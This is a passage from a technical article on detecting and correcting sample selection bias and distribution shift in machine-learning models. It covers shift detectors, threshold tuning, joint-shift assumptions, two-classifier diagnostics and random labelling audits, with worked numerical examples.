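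TableShift can't show how often shifts are harmful, because Gardner and colleagues included only tasks in which accuracy differed significantly. They also write that nearly all real shifts mix changes in P(x), P(y) and P(y|x). They found that larger changes in the class proportions went with larger losses of accuracy. This somewhat supports monitoring for label shift, although a model's predictions can hide such a change, as they did at the specialist clinic.

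The two benchmarks seem to give conflicting results on whether a model that does well on the source data will also do well on the target data. Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between source and target accuracy. Liu and colleagues found a much weaker relation in the six pairs of places in the table, where source accuracy explained between 4% and 51% of the variation in target accuracy. Part of the difference is probably due to Gardner and colleagues pooling all 15 tasks. A task that is hard on the source data is usually hard on the target data too, which produces a correlation even if the models rank differently on source and target data within each task.

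For the simulated age shift, source accuracy explained 84% of the variation, so choosing the model that does best on a biased sample seems safer when selection depended only on the features.

### Harder rows or a worse model

When accuracy falls after selection, the model may be worse than one trained on unbiased data, or it may be as good as possible but applied to rows that are harder to predict.

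The thousand-row example shows the second case. The best model predicts y=1 when x=1 and y=0 otherwise. It is right for 60% of rows with x=1 and 80% of rows with x=0, so it is right for 70% of the population. In the sample selected on x, three quarters of the rows have x=1, so accuracy falls to 65%. Retraining would not help, because the same model is also the best for the sample.

The age shift in WhyShift may be mostly of this kind. Liu and colleagues took 80% of the source data from people aged 25 or under and 20% from older people, then reversed the proportions in the target data, which is selection on a feature. XGBoost lost 11.2 points of accuracy. But the label was whether someone earned more than $50,000, and few people under 25 do. A model can reach high accuracy on young people by almost always predicting a low income, so accuracy would probably have fallen even for a model trained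 on everyone.

A measure called relative regret separates the two cases. It is the target error of a model trained on source data, divided by the lowest target error any model of the same type achieves, minus 1. It is zero if the rows have only become harder to predict. If the model's error is 24% and the lowest is 20%, the relative regret is 0.2.

Liu and colleagues calculated relative regret for five familiar datasets by training on the largest group by sex and race and testing on the smallest. In Adult, these were white men and non-white women. The relative regret was small in all five, so a model trained only on the largest group was nearly as good for the smallest group as one trained on that smallest group. A shift detector might well detect the shift in such a case, even though the selection did the model little harm.

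### Which learners selection harms

Zadrozny tested directly whether selection makes models worse. In the Adult data, the experiment made people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training sample. It compared models trained on these samples with models trained on random samples of the same size, up to about 20,000 rows, and repeated the comparison 50 times at each size. All the models were tested on the same unbiased data, so any gap in performance came from the training sample.

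Four learning algorithms gave four different results:

- With logistic regression, the gap shrank as the samples grew.
- With naive Bayes, the error of the biased models went up as they received more data.
- With C4.5, which builds decision trees, the biased models did surprisingly well.
- With a soft-margin support vector machine, the error fell as the samples grew, but the gap stayed.

This bias would be very easy to detect. If 30% of a population is under 30, the selection raises that share to 79%, which a per-feature test would usually flag with a few dozen rows. But the same bias is nearly harmless to one model and harms another more as the data grows, and it is impossible to tell from the features alone which case applies.

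Zadrozny explains the differences by dividing learning algorithms into local and global. With unlimited data, a local learner's output depends only on P(y|x), which selection on the features doesn't change. A local learner therefore eventually reaches the same model from a biased sample as from a random one, provided every kind of row has some chance of inclusion. A global learner's output also depends on P(x), which selection does change.

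Logistic regression estimates P(y|x) directly, so Zadrozny classes it as local. A Bayesian classifier takes a less direct route through Bayes' rule:

P(y|x) = P(x|y) · P(y) / P(x).

Selection on x can change all three terms on the right, but the changes cancel. Naive Bayes breaks this cancellation because it treats the features as independent within each class and replaces P(x|y) with a product of separate frequencies. For example, in a sample with too many young people, the share of married people among high earners will be too low. The other frequencies in the product don't correct this error, and neither does a larger sample selected the same way.

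A soft-margin support vector machine draws a boundary between the classes while limiting the total penalty for rows too close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it. If selection makes young people more common in the sample, their penalties make up more of the total, and the boundary moves to reduce them.

Decision trees did not suffer as Zadrozny had expected. She expected harm because selection can change the class proportions on either side of a split, which a tree uses to choose its splits. One possible explanation is that selection distorts the choice of splits but not the class proportions within the final groups, where most of the relevant features are already fixed.

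Fan, Davidson and colleagues, including Zadrozny, later corrected this division in *An Improved Categorization of Classifier's Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias*. They argue that whether an algorithm is local or global depends on the dataset, specifically on whether the algorithm can represent the true P(y|x). The original analysis was based on the unstated assumption that logistic regression can do this and naive Bayes can't.

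Suppose a population has equal numbers of young, middle-aged and old people, and the label is whether someone works full time. Full-time workers make up 20% of the young, 80% of the middle-aged and 30% of the old. A simple learner can only predict "yes" for everyone above some age and "no" for the rest, or predict "no" for everyone. Selection keeps old people with probability 0.9 and everyone else with probability 0.3, so the old make up 60% of the sample.

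| Rule | Error in the population | Error in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" for the middle-aged and old | 37% | 50% |
| "No" for everyone | 43% | 38% |
| "Yes" for the middle-aged only | 23% | 26% |

The simple learner's two best options are the first two rules. It would choose the first if trained on the population but chooses the second when trained on the sample, so selection raises its error on the population from 37% to 43%. A learner that can treat each age group separately chooses the third rule in both cases, so selection does not harm it.

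The correction by Fan and colleagues makes the theory harder to apply, because the true P(y|x) is unknown for real data, so nobody can be sure that a model is safe. The correction also gives a reason to expect flexible models to handle selection on the features better, if they have enough data from the parts of the population that selection made rare. This reasoning doesn't apply when selection also depends on the label, because that misleads even an ideal learner.

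### Estimating accuracy from a biased sample

Selection can mislead people about a model's accuracy even when it doesn't harm the model. A model that is right for 70% of the population has an accuracy of 65% on the sample selected on x.

Zadrozny proved that weighting corrects this if selection depends only on x. Each row is weighted by P(s=1)/P(s=1|x), so rows that were unlikely to enter the sample count for more. In the example, the weight is 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, for rows with x=1 and 0.6/0.3, or 2, for rows with x=0. The sample has 450 rows with x=1 and 150 with x=0, so after weighting each group counts as 300 rows. The estimated accuracy is then the average of 60% and 80%, which is the correct 70%.

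The correction fails if selection also depends on the label. In the sample selected on both x and y, the same model is right for 81% of the rows. Weighting by x makes the features match the population exactly, but the accuracy estimate stays at 81%, which is 11 points too high, because the model's accuracy among rows with x=1 has risen from 60% to 82%.

Two papers from June 2026 address this problem. Liu, Wang and Altman look for an upper bound on the effect of selection, which is useful when an exact correction isn't possible. *Beyond the Training Distribution* deals with evaluation under selective labels.

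If some target rows can be labelled, a domain classifier can help choose which ones. Rabanser and colleagues label the rows that the classifier most confidently assigns to the target data and measure the model's accuracy on them. In their image experiments, this separated harmful shifts from harmless ones using labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. But the classifier ranks rows by their features, so when selection depends on the label and leaves the features balanced, it has no basis for its ranking, and it is better to label a random sample of target rows.

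## What makes selection bias easier to detect?

The easiest way to improve detection is to get more out of the detectors already in use. Anything beyond that requires an assumption about how the selection worked, labels for some target rows, or records of how rows entered the data.

### Thresholds tuned to each dataset

Some of the misses in the 2021 benchmark came from detectors with stricter thresholds than intended. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt corrected for this by measuring each detector's p-values when nothing had shifted. They split the source data at random into two parts 100 times, ran the detector on each pair and recorded the p-value. They then set the threshold so that 5% of those p-values fell below it. Both parts come from the same data, so any alarm is false, and this threshold gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

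This raised the soft black-box detector's threshold on two-class datasets from 0.025 to an average of 0.089. Dropping the Bonferroni correction would have raised it only to 0.05. The rest of the increase probably comes from tied values. A random forest of 100 trees can give only about a hundred different probabilities, and when one class is rare, most rows get a probability at or near zero. Ties make the p-values of a KS test too large. On the three most unbalanced datasets, the p-values clustered near 1 when there was no shift.

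A threshold set from a hundred random splits is only rough, and its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. A thousand splits would narrow that range to roughly 4% to 6%. Random splits also leave out ordinary week-to-week variation, so the threshold can still be too low for a live system.

Tuning helps only when a test is at least weakly sensitive to the bias, as a KS test is when features have become slightly less spread out.

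### Pairing detectors

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt also tried three combinations of detectors that test different things. Two run the soft black-box detector alongside a feature-based one and correct for the extra test. The third adds the model's predictions to a domain classifier's input columns. The table compares the tuned combinations with per-feature tests alone, at 1,000 rows.

| | Per-feature tests alone | Soft black-box + per-feature | Soft black-box + domain classifier | Domain classifier on features and predictions |
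|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint subsampling | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Feature-by-feature subsampling | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Knock-out | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Only-one | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy over all shifts | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The first pair is the best of the three. It detects selection on the label much better than per-feature tests do, as one would hope after adding a detector designed for label shift. On joint subsampling it reaches 0.34, below the 0.38 of PCA alone, although a gap that small means little with 21 datasets. None of the combinations included PCA, so the benchmark has no result for PCA with the soft black-box detector, which would be the obvious pair to try for this bias.

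It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from pairing, because the rise in accuracy from 0.69 to 0.75 combines the effects of pairing and tuning, and Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt give no detection rate for tuned per-feature tests alone. Their efficiency ranks suggest that much of the gain came from tuning. On joint subsampling, tuning improved the per-feature test's average rank among six single detectors from 3.29 to 2.31.

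The pair may also have raised too many false alarms. Averaging its ten detection rates with a perfect score for the case without a shift gives an accuracy of 0.78, but the published figure is 0.75. If Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt computed accuracy as they describe, the pair raised false alarms in roughly 20% to 40% of the comparisons without a shift. Its false-alarm rate would be worth measuring before adopting it.

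### False alarms under daily monitoring

A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate that runs every day for a month will raise 1.5 false alarms on average, and at least one in about 79% of months. In Singh's simulation on the Adult data, KS tests raised at most 0.4 false alarms in 30 days. Tuning them to exactly 5% would make false alarms almost four times as common. That increase may be worth accepting to catch more selection bias, but only if someone still investigates the alarms.

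An untuned threshold can cause constant false alarms on small samples. The population stability index, popular in credit scoring, sorts a feature's values into bins and adds up (target share − source share) · ln(target share / source share) over the bins. A common rule raises an alarm when the index exceeds 0.2. Singh found that, with no shift, this rule raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 rows per day, on 12 days with 150 rows, and on none with 300. With ten bins and 50 rows, chance alone produces an index of about 0.18 for each feature, so a limit of 0.2 is too low to be useful at that size.

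A sequential test limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, not just on each day. The one in *What Changed?* works like a series of bets, starting with one dollar, that the data have shifted. If they haven't, the bets are at best fair, so the chance that the dollar ever grows to $20 is at most 5%, however long the betting continues. The monitor raises an alarm only when the money passes a limit like this. In the paper's experiments, this produced no false alarms and lengthened the detection delay by about 20%.

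### Assuming that selection used only a few features

No threshold can reveal whether selection depended on the label. An assumption sometimes can.

Chen and colleagues propose an assumption called sparse joint shift. Under this assumption, the label and a few features may shift together in any way, but among rows that agree on the label and those features, the other features keep their distribution. Tasche (2023), in *Sparse Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, proved that this is the same as requiring the ratio of target to source frequencies to depend only on the label and the shifted features. For a selected sample, the ratio is proportional to the chance of inclusion. The assumption therefore means that inclusion depended only on the label and a few features.

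Chen and colleagues give an example using COVID-19 test records. In their source data, 40% of both young and old people test positive. In the target data, 50% of the young and 80% of the old do. This is label shift within each age group, although the overall change is neither label shift nor covariate shift. The usual label-shift calculation therefore works when applied to each group separately. Suppose a model flags 80% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people in both groups. Among the old, the flagged share rises from 44% to 68%, and (0.68 − 0.20)/0.60 gives the correct infection rate of 80%. Among the young, the flagged share rises from 44% to 50%, and the same calculation gives the correct rate of 50%.

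The analyst doesn't know in advance that age is the feature to split on. For tables of categorical data, the method of Chen and colleagues tries every feature set of a chosen size and keeps the one that best reproduces the target features. In the COVID-19 example, it selected age and estimated that the model's accuracy had changed by 16.7 points. The true change was 15.5 points. A method that assumed label shift estimated 26.3 points, and one that assumed covariate shift estimated 1.6.

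The method's advantage was smaller on real differences between US states and between years. Across three datasets, its two versions had typical errors of 1.7 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.1 to 5.2 for the methods that assume label shift or covariate shift. On the health insurance dataset, one version did slightly worse than the method that assumes label shift.

The sparse joint shift assumption gives a unique answer only if at most half of all the features shift and the remaining features still help to tell the classes apart when the shifted ones are held fixed. Under these conditions, no bias of this kind can leave P(x) unchanged. If one did, "nothing has shifted" would fit the target features equally well, and the answer would not be unique. Sparse joint shift therefore removes the blind spot for balanced selection by assuming that such selection doesn't occur. If inclusion depended on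 the label and most of the features, the method would still return an answer, and the unlabelled data might not reveal that it was wrong.

Joint subsampling doesn't fit the original definition, because distance from the mean involves every feature. Tasche (2023) widens the definition to cover selection on a single quantity computed from the features, such as their distance from a fixed point. This would allow a version of joint subsampling that also depends on the label. Tasche also points out inconsistencies in Chen and colleagues' estimation procedures that could keep the procedures from finding the best solution.

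### Assuming that selection factorizes

Tasche's 2026 paper starts from factorizable joint shift, in which the chance of inclusion is the product of one factor that depends on the features x and another that depends on the label y. This assumption alone doesn't determine the two factors when only the target features are available, because many pairs of factors can produce the same feature distribution.

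Tasche narrows the possibilities by adding a requirement, that the x factor average to 1 within each class. The y factor then accounts for the whole change in class proportions. An iterative procedure looks for a solution:

1. Start with the source class proportions.
2. Use them to work out the class probabilities of each target row.
3. Average those probabilities to get new class proportions, and go back to step 2.

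In the thousand-row example, 67% of the 540 rows selected on the label are positive. The first pass gives 44%, which is the covariate-shift answer, the second gives 48%, and later passes approach 67%. For the 600 rows selected on x, the first pass gives the correct answer, 50%, but later passes move towards 100%. Each pass improves the fit to the features, but a better fit isn't evidence that the added requirement is true.

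Knowing the target's class totals helps much more. The balanced sample from the thousand-row example has the same feature distribution as the population, but 60% of its rows are positive instead of 40%. Suppose the analyst knows that 60% figure but has no labels for individual rows. Assuming factorizable joint shift, the analyst can rescale the rows and columns of the population's table in turn until they match the sample's feature and class totals, which survey statisticians call raking. This gives a positive share of 0.80 for x=1 and 0.40 for x=0, which is closer to the true values of 0.84 and 0.36 than the population's 0.60 and 0.20 are. The remaining error arises because this selection doesn't factorize.

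### Two classifiers and some labels

Labels for both datasets make it possible to measure a change in P(y|x) directly. Oda's method does this with two ordinary classifiers:

1. Take equal numbers of labelled source and target rows and mark each row with its dataset.
2. Train one classifier to predict the dataset from x.
3. Train a second classifier to predict it from x and y together.
4. Score both on rows they were not trained on, using the log loss, which is −ln of the probability a classifier gave to the correct dataset.
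5. Subtract the second average loss from the first.

Two classifiers can be trained to predict which dataset, Z, a row came from, one using only the features X and the other using X and the label Y. If P(y|x) is the same in both datasets, the label adds no information about Z once the features are known, and ideal classifiers would have equal losses. Otherwise, the difference between their losses estimates the information the label adds, I(Z; Y|X). The first classifier's loss gives the information in the features alone, I(Z; X).

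In the balanced sample, the first classifier does no better than chance, and its loss is 1 bit. Rows with x=1 and y=1 make up 42% of the sample and 30% of the population, so the second classifier gives such a row a 58% chance of coming from the sample. Its average loss is 0.962 bits. The 0.038-bit difference measures the part of the bias that no label-free detector can find.

Oda tested whether ten measures of shift would rank pairs of datasets with a change in P(y|x) above pairs in which only the features had shifted. Some of the 202 pairs were synthetic, and others were built from electricity prices and the Covertype forest data. The two-classifier method and a nearest-neighbour estimate of the same quantity ranked them all correctly, each with an AUC of 1.0. MMD ranked every pair the wrong way round, with an AUC of 0.0, and the other measures scored between 0 and 0.90.

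Oda made the real-data pairs with shifted features by sampling rows unevenly according to their features, which is a form of selection bias. The method correctly detected no change in P(y|x) in these pairs. The experiment did not test selection on the label, though, because the changes in P(y|x) came from relabelling rows.

The difference can be too large if the first classifier is poor, and too small if the second one is. Oda built a case in which only the spread of the features changed, and the label was related to their distance from the centre. Logistic regression couldn't learn the change in spread from x but detected part of it through y, so it falsely indicated a change in P(y|x). Gradient-boosted trees did not make this error. Joint subsampling changes the spread in the same way, so logistic regression is a bad choice for diagnosing joint subsampling.

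The method also can't compare the datasets where they don't overlap. If a bank trains its model only on applicants with credit scores above 600, the difference in losses is zero for applicants below 600, which an analyst could easily misread as a good result.

### Diagnosing the type of shift

*What Changed?*, a companion paper by Oda, turns the method into a monitor with three kinds of alarm: a change in P(y|x), a change in the features only, and "incomparable", for when the features separate the datasets almost completely. In ten runs on each of four kinds of simulated stream, the monitor detected every shift, identified its type correctly, and raised no false alarms. However, the streams were simple and none included selection bias. With only 40 runs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 9%.

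Diagnosing the type of shift can save labels. When only the features had shifted, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points. But the monitor needs labels to detect a change in P(y|x), so delaying them by 1,000 rows delayed detection by 1,000 rows. For a bank that waits years to learn whether a borrower has repaid, the monitor would mostly detect changes in P(y|x) years late, although its test on the features would still work immediately.

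The paper also compares the monitor with WATCH, a 2025 method that tracks how unusual each new row or prediction is and tries to separate the two kinds of shift. In Oda's reimplementation, WATCH detected sharp changes within about 50 rows, while the two-classifier monitor needed at least 500. But WATCH missed three of five gradual-looking threshold changes and raised false alarms on two of five unshifted streams.

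Average accuracy can hide serious harm to a small group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes SHIFT, a method that searches for such groups. The user sets the minimum group size and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. SHIFT uses part of the labelled data to find the group that seems worst affected and the rest to test whether its loss is real. It runs one test for losses due to changed features and one for losses due to a changed P(y|x).

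In simulations with 8,000 rows per dataset, SHIFT detected a change in P(y|x) confined to a subgroup in 56% of runs, compared with 26% for a kernel test of conditional independence and 6% for MMD. When one feature changed within a subgroup, SHIFT detected the change in 94% of runs and MMD in 46%.

A second stage looks for variables that could explain the loss. SHIFT flags a variable when the data don't rule it out, so it will flag too many when there are few rows. In one case study, a model that predicts hospital readmission lost 6.1 points of accuracy when it moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits, and Singh and colleagues found that the hospitals had extracted that column differently. After the team corrected it, the changed features no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup. Because the two hospitals treat different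 populations, a label-free alarm could have led the team to correct for selection bias, which wasn't the cause.

### When the labels are selected too

All of these methods assume that the labelled target rows represent the unlabelled ones, which is often false. For example, a retailer learns about faulty listings from complaints, and a bank learns about repayment only from people it lent to.

Selective labelling can make a detector report a shift that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Suppose the target data are a fair sample of the thousand-row population, with 40% positive rows, but positive rows are three times as likely to get a label. Then 67% of the labelled rows are positive, and the two-classifier method reports a change in P(y|x). If the target data are instead the 540 rows selected on the label, and negative rows are three times as likely to get a label, the labelled rows look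 exactly like the population and the method detects no shift.

Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, measured this kind of bias on 46,418 records of US housing prices. They labelled 1,000 rows at a time, making expensive homes two, five or ten times as likely to get a label, and estimated how price depends on income and two other features. Six methods, including a plain analysis of the labelled rows, all gave biased estimates, and the bias generally grew as the selection got stronger. The study estimates regression coefficients rather than detecting shifts, but in both cases the problem arises because P(y|x) among the labelled rows differs from P(y|x) among all rows.

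Comparing the features of labelled and unlabelled rows catches only some of these problems, so Song and colleagues advise relying on the study's design instead of a statistical test.

### Random audits

The design that works is a random audit, which means choosing target rows at random and getting a label for every one. It can detect balanced selection that would otherwise be missed, without any assumption about how the selection worked. It also works when changes cancel out in the model's predictions, as they did at the specialist clinic.

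An audit can be fairly small if the drop in accuracy is large. Suppose a model was right for 80% of source rows. Detecting a fall to 70% in four out of five audits takes about 140 labels, while detecting a fall to 75% at the same rate takes about 530.

The model's predictions can reduce the number of labels an audit needs. Prediction-powered inference, which Song and colleagues review, averages the model's predictions over the unlabelled rows and adds the average error found in the audit. In the balanced sample, the model predicts that 40% of rows are positive, and the audit would show that this is about 20 points too low, giving a corrected estimate of 60%. With plenty of unlabelled rows, 100 audited rows would be about as informative as 130 without the predictions, a modest gain because the model is mediocre.

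The audited rows must stay out of the model's training data. When Song and colleagues trained a model on the rows they also used to correct it, the 90% confidence intervals for three of four coefficients contained the true value only about half the time.

In an audit, an analyst can label a larger share of the rows that a domain classifier scores as unusual, as long as every row has some chance of being selected and the analyst records that chance. Weighting each labelled row by one divided by its chance of selection corrects for the unequal sampling. The method fails if some selected rows never get a label, for example because people refuse to answer, since refusal is a further selection step with unknown chances.

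### Records of how rows got in

Some biases can't be detected only because a column is missing, such as income in the heart disease example. If both datasets include that column, a per-feature test can find the bias. The column is worth recording even if the model never uses it, because a detector can still test it.

Organisations that do the selecting are best placed to detect selection bias. A bank can save the inputs to its approval rule and each applicant's chance of approval. It can then see exactly which kinds of applicants the training data underrepresent and correct for this by weighting. But weighting can't correct for applicants who have no chance of approval under a strict cut-off, because the training data contain no rows for them.

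Comparing the sample with outside totals is an easier check. The number of rows received divided by the number expected gives an estimate of P(s=1), which Hein's bounds require. A reliable count of positive cases, such as the CDC's count of vaccine doses, can expose a bias that demographic weights have hidden. This comparison can show that the sample's total is wrong, but not which rows are missing. It also misses selection that changes P(y|x) in opposite directions for different groups if the total stays the same.

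None of these checks covers people missing from the dataset unless someone collects data on them. A random audit of a bank's current borrowers can show whether the model still works for them, but not whether it would work for applicants the bank rejected. To learn that, the bank would have to lend to a few randomly chosen rejected applicants and wait to see who repays.
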